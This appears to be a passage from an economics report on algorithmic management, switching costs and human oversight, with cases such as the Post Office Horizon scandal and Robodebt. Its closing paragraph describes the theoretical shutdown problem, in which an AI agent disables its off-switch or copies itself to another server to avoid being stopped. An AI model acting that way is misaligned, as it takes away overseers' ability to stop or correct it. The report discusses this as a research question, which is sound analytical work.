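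Monitoring becomes attractive to an employer when pay can't fall, for instance because of a minimum wage. Suppose the warehouse has 100 workers who each add 25 euros an hour and earn the minimum of 15, so its profit is 1,000 euros an hour. If e is 0.5, about 7 workers leave when monitoring begins. The other 93 now bring in 11 euros each after wages, up from 10, and profit rises to about 1,024 euros. The warehouse therefore introduces monitoring, even though the workers lose more than the warehouse gains. If e is 1, about 13 workers leave and profit falls to 953 euros, so the warehouse is better off without monitoring.

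The same reasoning applies to software that dictates a picker's route or pace. It also suggests that a minimum wage alone can't protect workers from harsher supervision. An employer has reason to listen mainly to the workers who might leave. If those with nowhere else to go dislike the software most, their dislike has very little effect on the employer's decision.

### What online labour markets show

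On the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters (the employers) post small tasks such as labelling pictures. Workers can move from one requester's task to another's in seconds, so employers would seem to have almost no power. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured how workers on the site responded to pay.

Dube and colleagues first tracked several hundred thousand batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and recorded how quickly workers took them. Well-paid tasks may also be harder, so simply comparing pay with speed would be misleading. The researchers therefore used machine learning to predict both pay and speed from each task's description and other features, then checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted were also taken faster than predicted. Raising the pay by 10% shortened the wait by only about 0.8%.

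They also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. In three of them, different workers saw the same task at different rates, and the elasticity was between 0.05 and 0.11. In the other two, people who had already accepted a task could do more of it for a random bonus, and the elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.5. The weighted average across the experiments was 0.14.

Taken literally, a labour-supply elasticity of 0.1 would let requesters pay workers only 9% of the value they add. Requesters may not have used all this power, and many probably didn't know they had it. But the experimental and observational estimates are close, which makes the result hard to dismiss as chance.

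An employer can have a lot of power over workers who are free to leave at any moment. High switching costs are a poor explanation for this power, since moving to another task is very easy. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers have strong preferences for particular tasks or find it too much effort to work out which task is best. Making it easier to move between employers would therefore probably have little effect on that power.

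The study provides much less evidence about algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. It measured responses to pay for tasks that often take minutes, not responses to tracking or to orders from an app. It also measured the power of individual requesters, not the power of Amazon, which sets the rules of the site. A courier who objects to how an app directs her has to leave the app, because choosing another customer on it wouldn't solve the problem.

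A worker who quits a platform may leave her ratings behind. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could restrict a task to workers whose previous work had a high approval rate. Workers kept that record when they changed requesters, but would normally start without it on a rival site. Suppose a freelance translator earns 20 euros an hour with a good record, but would earn only 12 for her first 200 hours on a new platform. Moving would cost her 1,600 euros, so she would put up with a new rule even if avoiding it were worth 1,000 euros to her.

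Amanda Pallais's "Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets" (2014) offers experimental evidence that a record of public reviews is valuable to workers. Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on the freelance site oDesk and reviewed their work publicly. These workers did better in later jobs than applicants she had not hired, and more detailed reviews helped further. The experiment shows what workers gain from a first review, which is only a rough guide to what an established worker loses by leaving hundreds of reviews behind. Ratings also matter more on sites where clients choose a freelancer than on apps that send the nearest driver.

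### How much freedom workers have under algorithmic management

The largest recent source on employees in ordinary firms is an OECD employer survey, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). The survey covered over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* puts the overall share of firms using algorithmic management tools at 90% in the United States and 79% in the European countries.

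These shares are high because the definition is broad enough to include fairly ordinary software that assigns shifts or tracks working time. Tools that evaluate workers are rarer. The OECD puts their adoption at 40% in France, 27% in Italy and 11% in Japan, where monitoring tools are the most common kind, at 32%.

Many managers thought the tools improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. But they also worried about unclear accountability, logic that was hard to follow and too little protection for workers' health. Managers whose firms had not adopted the tools most often gave cost as the reason. If fear of losing staff held firms back, more managers might have given that as their main reason, although some who cited cost may have included the cost of replacing staff.

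Managers' answers can't show whether their workers are free to ignore an instruction. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current tools assist human managers rather than replace them, but often make work more intense. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed platform workers, and over 40% reported invasive monitoring, limited autonomy and game-like incentives, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a survey of about 1,400 European workers that mainly asked whether they knew their employer used such tools. Neither survey result shows how often workers depart from an instruction or what happens when they do.

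*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) draws on interviews with workers in American-style fulfilment centres, the big warehouses that pack online orders, where software tracks workers' activity. The workers felt that much depended on the manager. One manager might overlook a gap in the data while another pursued it, so workers tracked by the same software could be treated leniently on one shift and harshly on the next. A manager's override may therefore be more useful to a warehouse worker than her own formal right to object. Drivers and couriers who answer only to an app have no manager to make such allowances.

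People seem to dislike taking orders from software. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five pre-registered studies in which participants under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions. Some of them took live instructions from a manager based on GPT-3. This matters for the model because monopsony power is needed to explain monitoring only if workers dislike it.

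### Whether a tight labour market helps

In theory, workers have more freedom when jobs are plentiful. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew tested the first step of this argument in "The Unexpected Compression" (2023). When American employers struggled to find staff after the pandemic, young workers without a college education became more likely to leave low-paying firms and pay at the bottom rose quickly, which corresponds to an increase in e in the formula.

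Autor and colleagues studied pay and job changes, not whether workers could refuse an instruction. Being able to change jobs more easily does not necessarily give workers that power. An employer under pressure to keep its staff can raise pay and leave the software unchanged, or respond to a shortage of workers by automating more of the work.

A direct test would compare warehouses that belong to one company and run the same software, some in towns with 3% unemployment and others in towns with 8%. Researchers would count how often workers deviated from the software's instructions and how often managers punished them for it. If workers in the low-unemployment towns deviated more often and were punished less, the ease of finding another job would be a plausible reason, provided the warehouses did similar work. Comparing the same warehouses before and after another large employer opened nearby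 would be an even better test.

### UnitedHealth and the one per cent target

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleged that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from an algorithm's projections. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the algorithm, nH Predict, which estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

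Employees' freedom under the goal would depend greatly on how managers applied it. If it applied to each patient, employees would have almost no choice, because 1% of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied instead to the combined 1,000 days of an employee's 50 such patients, she could let one patient stay ten days longer, and allow more extra days if other patients went home early. She would still be under pressure to offset each extra day by shortening another patient's stay.

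UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services division, said in a statement quoted by Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that the tool is "used as a guide" to what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions depend on the government's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

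This denial and the alleged target could both be true. If employees made every decision but had to justify any departure from the projection, they would have formal authority, but much of the real authority would lie with the algorithm. The distribution of actual stays would help to show whether this happened. If stays ended on the projected day much more often than at similar insurers without the tool, UnitedHealth's account would be hard to believe. The comparison is essential because an accurate prediction would also cause some stays to cluster around the projected day.

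No court has decided whether the allegation is true. Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, Becker's reported. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request for UnitedHealth documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's. An amended scheduling order (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to present their experts on whether the case should become a class action. UnitedHealth filed a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September.

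Even a verdict might not show how free the employees were, because the plaintiffs are patients and their families. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they argue that they paid for a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. But the internal documents could show what happened to employees who missed the target. Clinical staff in the United States can usually find other work fairly easily, so if the company did hold them to within 1%, good outside options were not enough to protect their judgement.

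### Whether AI weakens workers' outside options

AI could also leave workers with fewer other jobs to move to. The best evidence that this has begun comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

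The 19% is a relative figure. If exposed jobs for young people fell by 10% while other jobs for them grew by 11%, the gap would be 19%.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education. They used a government household survey to compare June to August 2026 with earlier summers. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the graduates' unemployment rate as 7.3%, within the range of 6.3% to 7.8% since 2022. The rate didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate had not risen significantly either.

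These findings are compatible. Suppose 100 graduates would once have become programmers, and 19 of them now work in shops instead. Employment in programming is 19% lower, but nobody is unemployed. The 19% fall matters more to a junior programmer who objects to how her employer uses AI, because her prospects if she quits have got worse if she could only move to a shop job. Fairlie and Wu's result suggests that she could probably still find work of some kind.

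It is less clear that AI caused the decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, supports that explanation. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, it found that early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. However, the Harvard economist David Deming told NPR that junior hiring had started to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, OPB, 2026). He suspects the cause is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026.

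Remote work can explain why the decline started early, but AI could still have made it worse later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has kept widening since they first documented it in August 2025, when AI models could do much less. Fairlie and Wu themselves warn that graduates from 2027 onwards may suffer more than those of 2026.

So far, AI may have weakened outside options for young people in some occupations, but there is little sign that it has done so for experienced workers. This is mildly reassuring for human control, since experienced workers are usually the ones who know enough to overrule a system. It will be less reassuring when they retire if firms have hired too few junior workers to replace them.

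### Employers who require AI

Some workers can't refuse to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, said he had fired some engineers who had no good reason for missing his deadline to start using AI coding tools. A Pentagon official described a similar rule that required their team to run every piece of work through AI.

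These well-publicised examples show that some employers were willing to lose skilled engineers over such rules, but they don't show how common the rules are. An engineer who dislikes the rule can move to a company without one, but if most employers in the industry adopt it, even five job offers at higher pay could do little to help her avoid it.

An employer can require workers to use AI without requiring them to accept what it produces. An engineer could ask an assistant for code every morning and delete most of it, or question the assistant about the code, as the best learners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did. But if the employer also raises output targets on the assumption that AI saves time, workers may have to skip the checks and explanations to keep up, even though both are still allowed.

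### Agreements between unions and employers

Workers who can't afford to quit may be able to bargain together. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days. The agreement that followed barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software, though writers needed the studio's consent to use it. The right to refuse AI software is unusually direct, and is meant to reduce q, the chance of dismissal for refusing in the earlier formula, to zero.

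The writers won the agreement by striking for nearly five months, so their voice depended on a temporary, collective exit. Many warehouse workers would find it much harder to strike for that long. The agreement also couldn't guarantee that studios would commission as many scripts as before.

The same year, Las Vegas hospitality workers bargained for agreements with large casino companies that included severance pay of 2,000 dollars for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. The payment makes losing a job to automation less frightening, but it doesn't help a worker who is dismissed for ignoring the scheduling software.

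### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, tries to give similar protection to people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains that the directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Workers can ask for human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.

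Article 9 of the directive also gives workers the right to take their ratings and reviews with them, and requires platforms to provide free tools for doing so. But it does not oblige a rival platform to display those ratings or its customers to trust them. The translator's 1,600-euro loss would shrink only if the new platform recognised her old record. A new platform that wants experienced workers has a good reason to recognise it.

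Employee status may help workers more than the right to human review. A self-employed courier who declines too many orders may stop receiving them, whereas an employer usually needs a valid reason to dismiss an employee. Employees are also more likely to qualify for unemployment benefits, which reduce what they lose if they are dismissed. But employees generally have to follow reasonable instructions, so a courier who becomes an employee could lose the freedom to decline orders.

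Most workers don't have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but Europinione reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft by late November. Until a country acts, its workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The European Commission can take late governments to court, as it did with Germany, which was fined 34 million euros over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers.

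There are other risks besides delay. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that the German debate has increasingly narrowed to workers' legal status, so the rules on algorithms could be neglected. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the new law to reduce protections in other sectors.

### California's law on automated dismissal

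On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) sets out the main rules. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate or can't corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them.

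The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same information that the system used, which weakens the safeguard considerably. If a broken scanner made a warehouse worker look idle for two hours, a reviewer who reads only the scanner records will find that they support the system's decision. Asking the worker or her colleagues would be much more likely to expose the fault, just as phoning the contractor made the payment clerk's override useful. The law allows such evidence but does not require it. An employer may also try to avoid the rules by claiming that the system was only one factor among several.

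In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, as well as independent contractors. He objected that it imposed notification requirements even on businesses using "the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The narrower law therefore leaves employers free to let software decide a worker's shifts, route or pace.

The corroboration rule also does little for workers who openly refuse an instruction. If the warehouse worker leaves the heavy load where it is, the software may recommend a warning, and her manager can easily corroborate that she didn't move it. The rule does not require the manager to consider whether the instruction was sensible.

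## Case reports on public systems and the citizen's right to a human decision

Someone who distrusts the tax office's software can't file her tax return elsewhere, as she could move her money to another bank. She has to rely on appeals and, much more slowly, on elections. Neither puts as much pressure on a deployer as losing customers does. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim saves money if the claimant gives up, and a fault that harms 1% of voters rarely decides an election.

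### How Horizon's errors became convictions

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of the branches under contract. The state-owned Post Office chose their software, set their terms and could prosecute them, though they were contractors rather than ordinary citizens dealing with a government agency. A sub-postmaster could give up the branch but would still face any debt or prosecution.

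Branches regularly compared their cash and stock with Horizon's figures. If Horizon showed £5,000 more than the branch held, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. The software let sub-postmasters pay or accept the debt but not dispute it, so anyone who disagreed had to phone a helpline. They could see only part of the data they needed to find the cause of a shortfall. Fujitsu's staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied this for years.

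The courts did not correct the problem, because English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Defendants often had to get that evidence from the Post Office, which was also prosecuting them. People made every decision to prosecute and convict, but they relied on the same faulty accounts.

Disputing a debt in the civil courts could bankrupt a sub-postmaster. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, phoned the helpline dozens of times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He had no lawyer, lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs. For a sub-postmaster facing the same costs over a £5,000 shortfall, fighting would have made financial sense only with a more than 98% chance of winning.

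Eventually 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million, about £104,000 per claimant, but legal fees took most of it. The Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money on the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

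In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions, a few months after a television drama turned the scandal into a national political issue. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026) reports that officials had assessed about 1,000 people's cases by October 2025 and that the Act had quashed at least one conviction for 611 of them. In the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025), which covers England and Wales, 40 of the 944 records contained too little information to trace a conviction.

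Scotland had identified another 64 quashed convictions by February 2026 (Scottish Government, *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation*), and Northern Ireland had identified 12 people by September 2024 (Northern Ireland Department of Justice, *Post Office (Horizon system) Offences Act 2024*, 2024). Together these figures come to nearly 700, but they exclude convictions the courts had already overturned. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at more than 900.

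The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has heard 298 witnesses. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the first volume of his report, which covers the human impact and compensation. Williams described people who suffered illness, bankruptcy and wrongful imprisonment. According to The Independent, he found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty.

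The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full account of who knew what and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the five volumes due after Volume 1 were still some months away, partly because he must let people respond to criticism before he publishes it. In mid-November, Volume 1 was still the only one on the inquiry's website.

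### Why the Post Office still uses Horizon

The Post Office has also struggled to leave Fujitsu. Their contract dates from July 1999 and was originally worth about £847 million. UKAuthority's *Post Office to retain Horizon until March 2024* reported a £42.5 million extension to prepare for its end. The Stack later reported another one-year extension, to March 2025, and noted that the Post Office had already tried several times to get out of the contract.

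The Post Office was meanwhile building its own replacement, New Branch IT, but in October 2023 it became clear that the project was badly late. The Post Office's notice *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025) explains that Fujitsu would therefore stay until March 2026 for up to £63 million, a third of it for upgrades to the old system. The extension also ended Fujitsu's contractual duty to support prosecutions, about five years after the High Court's ruling. The Independent reported that the Post Office later dropped New Branch IT amid concerns about its cost.

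In November 2025 the Post Office published another notice with the same title, extending the contract to March 2027 for £41 million. It warned that a further 6 to 12 months might be necessary. The contract's total value had reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original figure, though that total may include adjustments for inflation. Procurement law allowed such an extension without competition if it added no more than 50% to the contract's original value. This limit applied to each extension separately, so the latest one, which added 4.8%, fell well within it.

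Both notices state that "a change of contractor cannot be made for technical reasons". Horizon combines five systems, runs on old code and would be difficult to hand over. These are real switching costs, but the Post Office had a reason to stress them, since the law required it to show that changing contractor wasn't feasible. It was also already looking for another company to run Horizon. The notices therefore show that the Post Office couldn't replace Fujitsu by March 2026, but not that it could never have done so. Starting earlier might have made a large difference.

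Accenture is now leading the transfer of Horizon's daily operations from Fujitsu, so the Post Office will change supplier before it can stop using the system. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported that the contract for new till software was still unsigned in June. In August, OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed the £141 million contract and would introduce the software in phases.

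The Post Office could have replaced Horizon, but it originally bore little of the harm from the system's errors. Sub-postmasters paid for shortfalls that didn't exist, and taxpayers are now compensating them. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* puts the payments at about £1.73 billion by September 2026, twice the contract's original value. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reported in July that Fujitsu had not yet paid any compensation directly to sub-postmasters, although it was discussing a contribution with the government. Burnat and Davidson's model assumes that a locked-in deployer recovers less from its supplier, and the case so far fits that assumption. But disputes about who was to blame could also explain Fujitsu's delay in paying.

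### Robodebt

Australia's government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposedly overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied their income for a longer period, usually a year. The scheme often divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while she receives benefits, then works for 13 fortnights at 2,000 Australian dollars each. She owes nothing, but averaging her earnings over the year gives an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200, the software calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and sends her a bill for 5,200 dollars.

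Officials had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from more than five years before. If they did not respond, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the averaged figure stood. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government wrongly claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. It collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly 2,000 dollars each.

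An appeal could succeed without changing the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in court but kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so others with the same problem could not easily learn of it. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court with help from a legal aid organisation, and the government cancelled her debt before the judge could rule on the method.

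A second legal aid client, Deanna Amato, finally obtained a ruling in November 2019, when the government conceded in court that her debt was unlawful. Days earlier, it had stopped relying on averages alone. It announced refunds in 2020. The lawsuits had already stopped the scheme before an election brought in a new government, which helped establish what had gone wrong by setting up a royal commission. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another 475 million dollars.

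Neither Horizon nor Robodebt was modern AI: Horizon was ordinary accounting software with bugs, and a calculator could reproduce Robodebt's mistake. Officials can just as easily treat an AI system's output as fact, withhold the records that would disprove it or settle one complaint without looking for others like it. Errors in an AI system may be harder to challenge as a group. Once the court had rejected Robodebt's income averaging, the same reasoning applied to every debt based on it, but an AI model may go wrong for different reasons in different cases, so one successful appeal could reveal much less about the next case. AI could also help citizens, for instance by making it cheaper to search old bank statements and prepare an appeal.

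### Rights to a human decision

Several laws now give people rights when software makes or shapes an important decision about them:

| Law | Who has the right | What they can obtain | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Protection from such a decision. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
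| UK rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone facing such a decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to give their view and contest it | Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records |
| California's privacy regulations | Consumers, workers and applicants dealing with businesses that the state's privacy law covers | Notice, an explanation of how the system was used and, in many cases, a way to opt out | No opt-out if the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring, admission, work allocation and pay decisions are also exempt |
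| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody individually, because it places a duty on suppliers | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Systems outside the high-risk category |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who believe that a decision based on certain high-risk systems has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if it has legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure, restrictions in other laws and cases where EU law already gives this right |

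The GDPR has protected people in the EU since 2018, but Article 22 is severely limited because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It would have done little for the sub-postmasters, since people decided to prosecute them. Article 22 also lets a benefits agency make solely automated decisions if a law authorises them. That law must protect people's rights, but Article 22 does not explicitly require it to give them a human reviewer.

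The EU's Court of Justice widened the protection in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it had made no decision. In economists' terms, the court looked at real authority as well as formal authority. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

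**The UK** used to prohibit solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, an organisation has generally been able to make one without sensitive data if it has a lawful basis and offers the safeguards in the table. Someone who doesn't know about the right to human intervention, or doesn't have time to use it, may therefore be left with an automated decision that the old rules would have forbidden.

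California's definition of human involvement is stricter than most. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets these conditions, the rules apply to important decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules don't cover public agencies, so a Californian may be able to use them to demand an explanation from a landlord but not from the benefits office.

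**Article 14 of the EU AI Act** requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can guard against relying on them too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

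Article 86, in a different chapter of the Act, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a claimant would probably struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027. Even then, she could use it to demand an explanation from a benefits agency, but not a new decision. A tax office's software may not count as high-risk.

### Whether the required human helps

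Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight of them can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they often can't do.

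He also argues that an unreliable reviewer can be worse than none. A government that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the official who checks each decision, and so win approval for a system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although other people chose the algorithm and set the workload. Green would therefore require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that their proposed oversight works, and to let the public review this evidence before they use the system.

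The objection to Green is that reviewers can help if they have enough time, information and authority. The experiments on override partly support this, since the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were wrongly low. An appeal also differs from routine approval because the reviewer knows that someone disputes the decision, and may see evidence that the software never had. For example, an official who hears that the student worked for only half the year can spot Robodebt's mistake in minutes.

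Good review costs money, though. An office with 50,000 disputed decisions a year would need about 16 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each, but fewer than two to spend three minutes. In either case, the office could tell the public that a person reviews every dispute.

Carney had the time, information and authority to decide his cases, and he got them right. But he couldn't stop the agency from sending the same kind of bill to other people. Green's critique is therefore most persuasive where governments use individual review as a substitute for checking the whole system. It isn't a good reason to deny someone an appeal, and Green's proposal to demand evidence would also help show which reviewers are useful.

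### How often people appeal and win

Few people appeal even when those who do usually win. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare Advantage plans, which insure older and disabled Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of these refusals, but 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 81.7% reversal rate may not hold for all refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 9.6% of all refusals (the product of the two percentages) and upheld another 2.1% on appeal. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.3%, so even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.6% to 97.9%.

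The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over its nH Predict algorithm allege that it has an error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if both numbers are right, we can infer very little from them about the error rate for the 99.8% who don't appeal.

People also often win appeals against decisions made mainly by officials. British tribunals have recently ruled for the claimant in about two thirds of hearings over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, so a high success rate is not evidence that software caused the errors. Courts rejected many sub-postmasters' defences before the software's faults came to light, so a low success rate would not prove that a system was accurate.

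Some people cannot afford to appeal even when it is free. A British benefits claimant pays no tribunal fee, but usually has to ask the department to reconsider first and may then wait months without the money. Going to court is much harder to afford. If a lawsuit costs 100,000 dollars, nobody will bring one over a Robodebt bill of 2,000. A thousand people with the same bill could together recover 2 million, but only if they find one another and somebody pays the lawyers in the meantime. Group claims and legal aid made such joint claims possible in Britain and Australia, after years in which individual complaints had changed little.

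Horizon and Robodebt show that a public system can harm large numbers of people who have a legal right to dispute its decisions. To find out how common such failures are, someone would have to re-examine decisions, including those nobody appealed, ideally in a random sample from many systems.

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse unemployed people of fraud. In 2017 the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 accusations from the previous few years. The software had made about 40,000 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. A person had played some part in about 22,600 others, and even so, 44% were wrong. The error rate may have been lower for these because staff caught many errors, or because they handled cases in which fraud was more likely.

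## Does economic lock-in lead to a loss of human control?

In most cases of lock-in so far, one group has lost control of a system while another has kept control. For example, the people whom Michigan's software wrongly accused of fraud couldn't switch it off, but the agency that ran it could. The larger worry about AI is that eventually nobody would be able to change course. Evidence about cloud contracts and accounting software is only partly relevant to that worry.

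### Three ways to lose control

A supplier can have power over its users, as Fujitsu had over the Post Office, which spent years trying to leave Fujitsu. People still control the system in such a case, but they aren't the people who depend on it.

A system can also become so useful that no one can afford to stop it. Suppose a country's banks all use one AI system for payments, and stopping it for a day would cost them 10 million euros. Engineers receive a warning that it may be corrupting accounts. The warning has a 5% chance of being right, and if it is, leaving the system on would cost 100 million. The expected damage is 5 million, so they leave it running. If the banks had enough fallback capacity to cut the cost of a day's shutdown to 2 million, the engineers would switch it off. They have the authority and the technical means to stop the system in both cases, but lock-in changes how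 they respond to the warning.

Finally, a system might itself act to avoid being stopped. *The shutdown problem* explains why this could happen with many different goals. An agent can usually achieve its goal better if it keeps running, so a powerful agent might disable its off-switch or copy itself to another server. This is a theoretical argument about future systems. Data on switching costs cannot confirm or refute it, so researchers would have to test how AI systems behave when someone tries to stop them.

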